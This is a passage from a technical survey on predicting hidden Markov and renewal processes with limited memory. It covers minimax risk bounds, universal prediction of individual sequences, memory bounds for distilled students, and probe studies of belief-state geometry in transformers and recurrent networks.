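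The choice of candidates also helped, because every model on the list already counts 0s and the data only had to determine how far to count. An unbiased search would have to include all unifilar models, whose number grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. In the published version of their paper, Marzen and Crutchfield estimate that the memory of a standard computer limits such a search to about 6 states. They conjecture that other priors would give similar growth. They report no test for processes with uncountably many causal states, where the rule predicts a power of N.

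### Fitting the hidden model instead of its states

The loss of K/N arises because the observer must estimate a separate forecast for each state. If the observer knows that two hidden regimes generate the symbols, four numbers determine the process: two probabilities of changing regime and two of emitting a 1. These numbers also determine every belief and forecast, however finely the observer divides the beliefs.

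Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, worked out how well anyone can predict under such an assumption. A predictor sees N symbols from an unknown stationary hidden Markov model with m hidden states and an alphabet of a symbols, and has to give probabilities for symbol N + 1. Its risk is the expected relative entropy between the true distribution, given all N symbols, and the predicted one, for the worst model in the class. Their main theorem puts the smallest possible risk at

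(ma/N) log(N/(ma)) + (m²/N) log(N/m²),

up to a constant factor. The upper bound needs N to be at least a constant times m(m + a). The lower bound holds if a ≥ m and N ≥ ma, or if N exceeds a fixed power of m. For a fixed number of hidden states and symbols, the risk is of order (log N)/N.

The theorem does not require the hidden states to mix, or different parameters to produce different processes. Han and colleagues point out that a chain is easy to predict if it almost never changes state, even though a short record is not enough to estimate its transition probabilities.

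Their predictor works as follows:

1. Assign a probability to any symbol sequence by summing over all the hidden sequences that could have produced it. Estimate the transition and emission probabilities along each hidden sequence from the counts so far, adding one to every count.
2. For each t from 1 to N, use these probabilities to forecast the next symbol from the last t symbols alone.
3. Average the N forecasts.

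The risk has two parts. The first is the redundancy divided by N, where the redundancy is the number of extra bits that a compressor built from step 1 would use because it does not know the model. The second comes from ignoring older symbols in step 2, and equals the average of h(t) − h(N) over the window lengths t. These window losses sum to at most the excess entropy E, which is at most log m, so the second part is at most (log m)/N. The bound that was too pessimistic for a single window length is enough here because only the sum matters.

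For the two-regime model, a machine with freely estimated forecasts has an excess loss of about N^(−0.8) with the best number of states, while the hidden model achieves about N^(−1), ignoring logarithms. An observer who fits the hidden model and then rounds its beliefs to K states gains little from making K larger than about N^(1/4), because beyond that point the rounding loss of K^(−4) is smaller than the loss from estimating the parameters.

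Han and colleagues' algorithm takes time N^(O(m² + ma)), which is polynomial in N only if m and a are fixed. For larger models, they give a fast algorithm that uses windows of order log N symbols and has a risk of order (log m · log a)/log N. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can improve on this risk by much more than a factor of log log N when m grows somewhat faster than log N, even with two symbols.

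Han and colleagues also treat renewal processes about which the observer knows only that the average gap is finite. The smallest possible worst-case risk is then of order 1/√N. A record of N symbols can contain at most about √(2N) different gap lengths, because the lengths can't add up to more than N, but a gap distribution can have infinitely many probabilities to learn. The predictor that reaches this rate takes too long to compute, and they leave open whether a fast one exists.

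The Simple Nonunifilar Source is both a two-state hidden Markov process and a renewal process. An observer who assumes two hidden states is guaranteed a loss of order at most (log N)/N, and one who assumes only a renewal process is guaranteed 1/√N. The source is far from the worst renewal process, though. Its long gaps are exponentially rare, so the observer can estimate only about log N counts, with a loss of order (log N)²/N.

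### Learning a state with few coordinates

An observer who does not know the form of the hidden mechanism may still suspect that a few numbers summarise the past. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, study this case for processes whose observations are vectors of d real numbers. Their predictive states correspond to causal states, and they assume that these states fill a bounded p-dimensional region defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

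They first show how to find coordinates for an unobservable state. They apply k randomly chosen cosine functions to the next m + 1 observations, where m is large enough for different states to give these observations different distributions. The expected values of the k functions, given the past, are k numbers that depend only on the state. If k is at least 2p + 1 and the distributions vary smoothly enough with the state, then with probability one different states give different numbers, so the numbers determine the next-step distribution exactly as the state does.

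One neural network then learns to predict the k numbers from past observations, and a second turns them into a probability density for the next observation. The main convergence theorem bounds the error of that density by a power of 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with a larger exponent when k is smaller. A process with a low-dimensional state needs fewer functions, so its bound is tighter. However, the exponent also shrinks as d(m + 1) grows, so the bound still depends on the dimension of the observations.

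The theorem has many more conditions than that of Han and colleagues. The dependence on the past has to fade exponentially, the observations need a bounded range and a density that stays above a positive minimum, and several unknown functions have to be smooth. The guaranteed rate is also slow. Even with one-dimensional states and observations, k = 3 and unlimited smoothness, the power is at most about 0.066, and reducing the error tenfold would take about 10¹⁵ times as much data. The bound also covers only the density at the true values of the k numbers. To extend it to the learned values, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi assume an error rate for the first network that they expect can be proved but do not prove.

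The two-regime model satisfies the conditions for the coordinates because its beliefs lie in the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, with p = 1. The convergence theorem does not apply to it because its symbols have no density. The theory also uses the dimension of the interval, which is 1, so the gaps that reduce the number of belief cells do not improve its results.

In simulations with known densities, the method performed about as well as a network that sees a window of past observations, whose length can grow with N. It did much better than that network on 41 measurements of the posture and movement of a single *C. elegans* worm over 3,395 time steps. Of the values of k that Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi tried, the smallest, 3, gave the best predictions. They take this as a sign that a few numbers summarise the worm's past, but caution that the true distribution is unknown. The results are averages over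 five training runs.

### Sequences without a source

All of these results assume a random source, even if the observer does not know the source. Other work assumes no source and seeks guarantees that hold for every possible sequence. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) surveys both settings. With a source, the benchmark is the perfect predictor, and every finite machine may fall short of it. Without a source, there is no true distribution to compare with, so the benchmark is the best machine of a given kind, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence.

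*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) defines the finite-state predictability of an infinite binary sequence as the smallest long-run fraction of errors that finite-state machines can achieve or approach when guessing each bit.

Minimizing the error rate can take far fewer states than perfect prediction. In the two-regime model, the best guess is always that the last symbol will repeat, because the belief is above 1/2 exactly when the last symbol was a 1. A two-state machine therefore has the same error rate, 30.8%, as a predictor with unlimited memory. Optimal prediction of the same process under log loss requires infinitely many states.

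To match the best constant guess, their predictor counts the 0s and 1s so far, guesses the more frequent symbol when the difference is clear and guesses at random when the counts are nearly equal. On any sequence of N bits, its expected fraction of errors exceeds that of the best constant guess by at most order 1/√N. The randomisation has to be gradual, because on 010101… a predictor that follows the majority and tosses a coin only when the counts are equal is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

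For a given machine with S states, one such counter per state gives an excess of order √(S/N), so S has to stay small compared with N. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* establishes the limit for machines whose states are contexts, strings of recent symbols that may differ in length. A predictor with slightly more contexts than the best such machine can match it on all sequences if the machine's number of contexts grows more slowly than N, but no predictor can if that number grows in proportion to N. This allows far more states than the N^0.2 of the two-regime model, but matching the best large machine is not evidence that a smaller one would do worse.

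Feder and colleagues also show that windows are enough in this setting. The error fraction of the best window predictor of length L exceeds that of the best S-state machine by at most

√(ln S / (2(L + 1))).

The proof resembles the one for the bound E/(L + 1). The machine's state carries at most log₂ S bits about any stretch of symbols, and the chain rule spreads this information over the L + 1 window lengths from 0 to L. This guarantee also requires many states, since coming within 0.1 of every two-state machine takes windows of 34 symbols, or about 17 billion states.

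These universal predictors keep counts that grow with the sequence, so they are not finite machines themselves. *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences* (Meron and Feder, 2004) restricts the universal predictor to K states, with or without randomness, and bounds its long-run excess over the benchmark as a function of K. *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences*, also by Meron and Feder, studies the same restriction for predictors that assign probabilities, under log loss and squared error. Memory limits these predictors however long the sequence is, because a machine with K states cannot keep an exact count of what it has seen.

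## What trained sequence models with limited capacity can represent

Neural sequence models learn from finite data and have finite memory. A network on a digital computer stores numbers at finite precision, so it is a finite-state machine, though usually one with a very large number of states. It therefore cannot predict exactly after every past of a process with infinite statistical complexity. But it may need very little memory to predict with only a small loss, and one or two numbers can be enough for small hidden Markov models.

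### Counting numbers, bits and updates

A belief over m hidden states is a list of m − 1 numbers, whether the process has three causal states or uncountably many. The two-regime model needs one number, and a recurrent network, which updates a vector of activations after each symbol, can track it with a single unit. Let the unit hold a number s and replace it after each symbol by

s′ = tanh(0.65 s ± 1.10),

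with the plus sign after a 1 and the minus sign after a 0. The forecast probability of another 1 is then 0.5 + 0.24 s. This works because the exact update also adds or subtracts a constant, in log-odds, and then squeezes the result into a bounded range. A direct calculation over the most common pasts puts the unit's excess log loss at about 0.00003 bits per symbol. A window of three symbols, which has eight states, loses 0.00005.

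Precision is not much of an obstacle either. Feng and Meng's construction needs about 22,000 grid points, or 15 bits, to generate the two-regime model with a total loss of at most 0.1 nats over a million symbols. One 16-bit number can hold that, and a model with ten hidden states and similar transition probabilities would need nine. The least possible loss with K states shrinks like K^(−4), so with the 65,536 values of a 16-bit number it is below 10⁻¹⁸ nats per symbol.

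The dimension of the belief matters more when the source has many hidden states. A belief over a million hidden states has 999,999 independent coordinates, and a layer with a few thousand activations cannot hold them all independently. A network with such a layer has to approximate the belief, for example by a product of separate beliefs about groups of variables, as Boyen and Koller did.

The update rule also limits what a model can represent, because storing a quantity, such as the count in the delayed-copy process, can take far less memory than updating it.

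### A carried state and a window that can be reread

Recurrent networks and state-space models both carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, though state-space models update it mostly linearly. Both are recursive machines, so the quantization bound applies with K = 2^b for a state of b bits.

A transformer computes each forecast from a window of up to L recent symbols. Its attention layers combine information from all positions in the window, so a symbol that did not affect one forecast can affect the next. Two windows that give the same forecast can therefore give different forecasts after the same next symbol. The bounds for finite windows apply here, so once the sequence is longer than the window, the average log loss is at least h(L), however many parameters the network has.

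Recurrent networks and transformers each do well on some processes that the other handles poorly. In the Even Process, a recurrent network only needs to track whether the current run of 1s is even or odd, which a transformer cannot recover from a window containing only 1s. The transformer does better on the delayed-copy process because it can count the last n bits afresh at every step.

Feng and Meng count any stored record of past symbols as part of the state, so by their measure the transformer's advantage requires extra memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of 100,000 tokens amounts to about 1.6 million bits.

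Small trained transformers can come close to the window limit. The research group Simplex (2025) reports that its trained networks' loss at each context position converges to h(L), an ideal predictor's uncertainty at that position. Some of the group's experiments use sources that combine several processes, so the network also has to infer which one is active.

In one example, each training sequence came from one of 29 coins with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30. If the coin is fair, an ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first toss and about 1.07 bits on the second, because the first toss makes a biased coin seem more likely. The loss returns to 1 bit only after many tosses. Simplex finds the same temporary rise in its trained networks. With such mixtures, the loss falls roughly as a power law in the context length, so a short window raises the loss more than it would for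 a single hidden Markov model that forgets quickly.

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) approximates the source by a model with a window of M symbols, approximates that model by a finite Markov model, and then proves a bound on the loss of a transformer trained on the finite one. The transformer's excess loss vanishes as the window and the resolution grow, provided that finite-memory models approximate the source well. For hidden Markov sources, filter stability and some regularity conditions are enough. The theorems assume near-optimal training by methods from stochastic control, so they do not show that ordinary gradient descent reaches the same loss.

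### How much memory a distilled student needs

In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher network. Feng and Meng apply the quantization bound to a teacher that generates text token by token after a fixed prompt. The teacher need not be stationary or come from a hidden Markov model. The student may be any network whose state depends only on the prompt and the tokens emitted so far, including a state-space model distilled from a transformer.

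The student's persistent state is everything that it keeps from one token to the next:

- the activations of all recurrent layers
- buffers and scaling factors that depend on the past
- attention caches, which store results computed from earlier tokens

Fixed weights and temporary computation within a step do not count toward the student's persistent state. If that state has b bits, the student's total relative entropy from the teacher over T tokens is at least twice the sum of the quantization errors for K = 2^b at the T steps.

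To turn this into a memory requirement, one has to know how fast the quantization error falls. Suppose that, averaged over the T steps, the best K distributions leave a squared error of at least c K^(−2/D). Here D is the quantization dimension of the teacher's next-token distributions and c is their quantization constant. With K = 2^b, a total relative entropy of at most ε nats requires

2 T c · 2^(−2b/D) ≤ ε,

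and solving for b gives

b ≥ (D/2) log₂(2cT/ε).

If the student may instead lose a nats per token, the requirement is b ≥ (D/2) log₂(2c/a) at every horizon.

With the illustrative values D = 10, c = 0.01, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the student needs at least 38 bits, and a forecast ten times as long raises this bound by about 17 bits. A state of a thousand 16-bit numbers has 16,000 bits. With the same c, T and ε, the bound would exceed this only if D were above about 4,200.

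Feng and Meng report no measurement of D for a real language model and call the scaling an empirical question, so no value should be assumed. A teacher with finite precision and bounded memory has only finitely many next-token distributions, so the power law can hold only up to some number of states K_max, and the formula applies only when 2^b ≤ K_max. Each distribution is a smooth function of the teacher's final activations, so D should not exceed the number of those activations. Within that bound, Feng and Meng offer only the heuristic that D should be large if the distributions vary along many directions of the teacher's state.

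The student's one-step losses add up to the total relative entropy only if the teacher generates the tokens and the student updates its own state as it reads them. The equality fails if the losses are averaged over ordinary text or if the student is given the teacher's cache.

A similar problem arises with prompts. Suppose the prompt is a fair coin flip and the teacher's first token repeats it. A student that can reread the prompt needs only one internal state to copy the teacher perfectly. Pooling the teacher's distributions over both prompts would give a quantization error of 1/4 for one state, and so a false lower bound of 1/2 nat on the loss.

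### Finding a belief in a network's activations

Experiments on belief representations usually train a network on a known hidden Markov model and then check whether its activations contain the exact belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next token in sequences from Mess3, a family of three-regime, three-symbol models that Marzen and Crutchfield had studied.

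Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear probe, a regression that maps activations to the exact belief. They applied it to the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. A two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional final residual stream reproduced the fractal set of beliefs. A belief over three states also needs two coordinates.

Several controls support the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training as the probe's error fell. A probe fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not imposing the expected shape.

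Shai and colleagues also found that the activations contain information not needed to predict the next token. Their Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, shows how beliefs can differ even when next-token predictions are the same. After both 01 and 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certainly 0 after 01, while after 10 it could be either.

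A good probe fit can be weak evidence that a network represents the belief in detail. In the two-regime model, a regression on the last symbol alone explains 94% of the variance of the belief (R² = 0.94). A network that kept only that one bit of the past would pass a probe test at that level, but it would miss all the finer structure that makes the statistical complexity infinite.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers on hidden Markov models of three difficulty levels. Probes recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, but did not reliably outperform probes on an untrained transformer. A baseline that used only the last four tokens predicted the beliefs at least as well.

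The trained networks' loss was about 0.02 nats per token higher than the exact Bayesian predictor's at every level. The similar gap across levels is weak evidence about the networks' capacity, because training stopped once the loss came within a tolerance fixed in advance. On the two-regime model, an excess of 0.02 nats would be about four times the loss of the two-state machine that remembers only the last symbol.

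Larger language models show related geometry without special training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B only long sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs on held-out data better than the controls, which included fits to random and shuffled beliefs. A probe fitted on one setting of a hidden Markov model's parameters worked on similar settings but poorly on dissimilar ones.

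For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted the belief better than the true next-token probabilities did. In Mess3, the three next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so a linear probe can recover the belief from them exactly, and no activations could do better.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved closer to ordinary language by training a student model on text in which a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced the wording. At the best layer, a linear probe predicted an ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.49. The state the probe rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The student's belief looks like a noisy copy of the ideal observer's, though some of the noise may come from the probe, since a network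 can also store a belief in a form that no linear map recovers.

### Why attention approximates the update

The exact belief update is recursive, but an attention layer processes all positions in parallel. At each position it forms a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions, and each vector depends only on the token at its own position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked which approximation to the belief such a layer can compute.

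Their answer starts from the long-run distribution π over hidden states and adds one independent correction for every past token:

approximate belief = π + Σ [P(current state | token at s) − π], summed over positions s.

Each correction is computed as if its token were the only one. The correction shrinks with distance from the token because the hidden chain's current state depends less and less on its earlier state. In Mess3, where the chain moves to each of the other two states with probability x, every further step multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x.

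For the two-regime model, the same formula gives these values:

| Past, latest symbol last | Exact belief in regime 1 | Sum of independent corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 11 | 0.777 | 0.884 |
| 01 | 0.656 | 0.596 |
| 0001 | 0.629 | 0.458 |
| 1111 | 0.782 | 1.022 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence. After four 1s it exceeds 1, so it is not a valid probability, and after 0001 it is on the wrong side of one half. The exact update avoids this because a belief already close to its maximum can rise only slightly.

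Piotrowski and colleagues found the predicted geometry in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. With x = 0.15, the attention weights were multiplied by about 0.55 at each step back in the sequence, matching the predicted factor of 1 − 3x, and hardly depended on which tokens occurred. The activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the set of exact beliefs. The layer's feedforward network, which acts on each position separately, then warped this fractal into approximately the shape of that set.

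The formula matched best when each regime's preferred symbol had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range, the measured geometry departed increasingly from the prediction. For example, the simple sum does badly for the two-regime model with a reliability of 0.9.

The theory also predicted how many attention heads a layer needs, where each head computes one such weighted sum. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the effect of a past token changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot reproduce these sign changes. Transformers with one head performed worse on these processes and represented the beliefs incompletely. In transformers with two heads, one head raised the belief and the other lowered it, and the network matched the prediction.

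The architecture caused this loss, since both cases had the same number of coordinates. However, all these results concern one-layer networks and a single family of models, and Piotrowski and colleagues expect further complications in deeper networks.

### Processes without a finite hidden Markov model

Some processes need infinitely many hidden states even to generate, so no belief over a finite list of hidden states exists for them. They can still have a small exact model called a generalized hidden Markov model, which assigns a matrix to each symbol and computes a word's probability by multiplying a starting vector by the word's matrices and then by a fixed final vector. Ordinary hidden Markov models compute probabilities the same way, but the generalized version also allows negative entries, as long as every word still gets a valid probability.

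Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on two such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. The Bloch Walk consists of the outcomes of repeated measurements on one qubit. Its four symbols are almost unpredictable. For example, the probability of a 0 after another 0 is about 0.269, compared with 0.25 if all symbols were equally likely. No finite classical or quantum system can generate the Moon process. Both processes have generalized models with three dimensions, one of which only fixes the normalisation, so two numbers describe each belief.

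Researchers trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), whose gates control what the state keeps. A linear map from the activations then reproduced the two-dimensional belief sets. They compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding mapped activations and found an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. When they instead fitted beliefs from a Markov model with windows of three symbols, the R² on these two processes was only 0.36 to 0.56. Untrained networks fitted the exact geometry poorly.

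The comparison shows that the networks did not use a separate direction for each three-symbol window, which would take 64 dimensions for the Bloch Walk, but the comparison does not rule out finer finite approximations, such as rounded points within the two-dimensional set.

Riechers and colleagues conclude that neural networks go beyond the limits of classical models with discrete memory, but note that activations are real numbers only up to machine precision. At that precision, a recurrent network is a finite machine that rounds its belief state after every symbol. An exact hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states, but the finite network can still approximate the process because the number of cells of width w needed to cover a two-dimensional set of belief states grows no faster than (1/w)² as w shrinks.

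### The shortfall of trained networks

A network with good geometry on small examples may still forecast poorly on harder ones. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*, tested recurrent networks on processes whose lowest possible error rate they could calculate. They built random unifilar models over a binary alphabet, each with 300 candidate states, of which about 240 remained after they removed transient states. The lowest possible error rate is typically about 25%, and the entropy rate about 0.5 nats per symbol.

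Much of the analysis concerns next-generation reservoir computers. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained. The next-generation version replaces the recurrent part with a record of the last few symbols, so it is a window predictor. Even after 15 symbols, the uncertainty about the next symbol is about 0.2 nats above the entropy rate, roughly as much as with no memory.

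Marzen and colleagues use Fano's inequality to convert this uncertainty into a lower bound on the error rate. For a binary symbol, a predictor with remaining uncertainty H must make errors at a rate of at least p, where p is the probability below one half at which a biased coin has entropy H. For windows of reasonable length, the error rate is at least about 40%, which is about 60% above the minimum of 25%. The 60% figure is a lower bound for all window predictors, however well they use the window, and not the measured shortfall of trained recurrent networks.

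One study trained four kinds of model on 100 of these processes: a next-generation reservoir that used the last ten symbols, two ordinary reservoirs, and an LSTM with 110 units. All four output layers had the same number of inputs. The LSTM did best, but its error rate was still about 1.5 times the minimum. Random guessing has an error rate of 50%, which is twice the minimum, so the LSTM achieved about half of the possible improvement over guessing.

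These processes have at most about 240 causal states, so their statistical complexity is below 8 bits. A state of 110 activations can hold far more than that, which suggests that the difficulty is learning hundreds of arbitrary transitions from data rather than storing the current causal state. Marzen and colleagues trained the LSTM at only one size, so we cannot tell from their experiment how its loss depends on memory.

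They also calculated limits for processes with infinite excess entropy, without training networks on them. In one family, h(L) exceeds the entropy rate by about 1/L, and a window predictor needs more than 1,000 symbols before the bound on its error rate comes within 10% of the minimum. In another example, a renewal process where the chance that a gap lasts at least n steps is 1/n, the bound on the error rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 with windows of five symbols. Because the average gap in this process is infinite, it has no stationary version, and these numbers must depend on where the calculation cuts off the long gaps.

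More training can reduce a network's loss at a fixed size. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters each on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The excess loss over the Bayesian predictor and the error of a linear probe for the belief both fell roughly as power laws in the number of steps.

In one network trained for 100 million steps, probe error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the activations approach a representation the network can realise, which is close to the exact beliefs but not identical to them. On the way, the activations can pass closer to the exact beliefs than where they end up. This toy model reproduces the shape of the curve but not its values.

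The sequences in this experiment had ten symbols, so each forecast used at most nine earlier symbols. There are only 29,524 such pasts, so an exact predictor needs finitely many states, not the infinite set of causal states. The remaining error reflects how the network computes and trains. Farrugia-Roberts leaves the effect of depth and width to future work.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) varies transformer depth. Its benchmark is a Bayesian predictor that is given the source's family but has to infer the particular source from the context. On one family with a hidden encoding, eight-layer transformers matched the benchmark at 1,024 tokens, but two-layer ones did not. Doubling the training time of the eight-layer networks lowered their loss further, so the remaining gap reflects limits of both size and training.

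Width is harder to interpret, because a narrow transformer can still reread its context window. A small, unreviewed experiment posted on a forum in 2026 trained toy transformers on sequences in which a random coin flip was useful for prediction only for a while. The activations still held information about the flip after that, although deleting it did not change the network's accuracy. Narrowing the residual stream did not remove the information, perhaps because attention could recompute it from the context. When the sequences contained many such flips, the narrower networks lost information about them, starting with the oldest.

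A recurrent network is a cleaner test of limited memory because it carries only its hidden state from one step to the next. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained LSTMs and GRUs with 16 to 256 hidden units on sequences from three kinds of grid walker, and reports each network's loss as a ratio to the Bayes-optimal loss. The geometry of the activations depended mainly on the task, though for one walker it also changed with network size. Nobody has shown that these tasks have infinite statistical complexity, and the paper does not compare the losses with a theoretical limit for each memory size.

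None of these studies compares a trained network's loss at several memory sizes with the least loss possible at each size, and no other published study appears to. The two-regime model would be a convenient first test, because much of its curve of least loss against memory size is known, from 0.117 bits per symbol with one state down to at most 0.0007 with four. An experimenter could train a recurrent network whose activations are rounded to K values after every symbol and see how close its loss comes to that curve.
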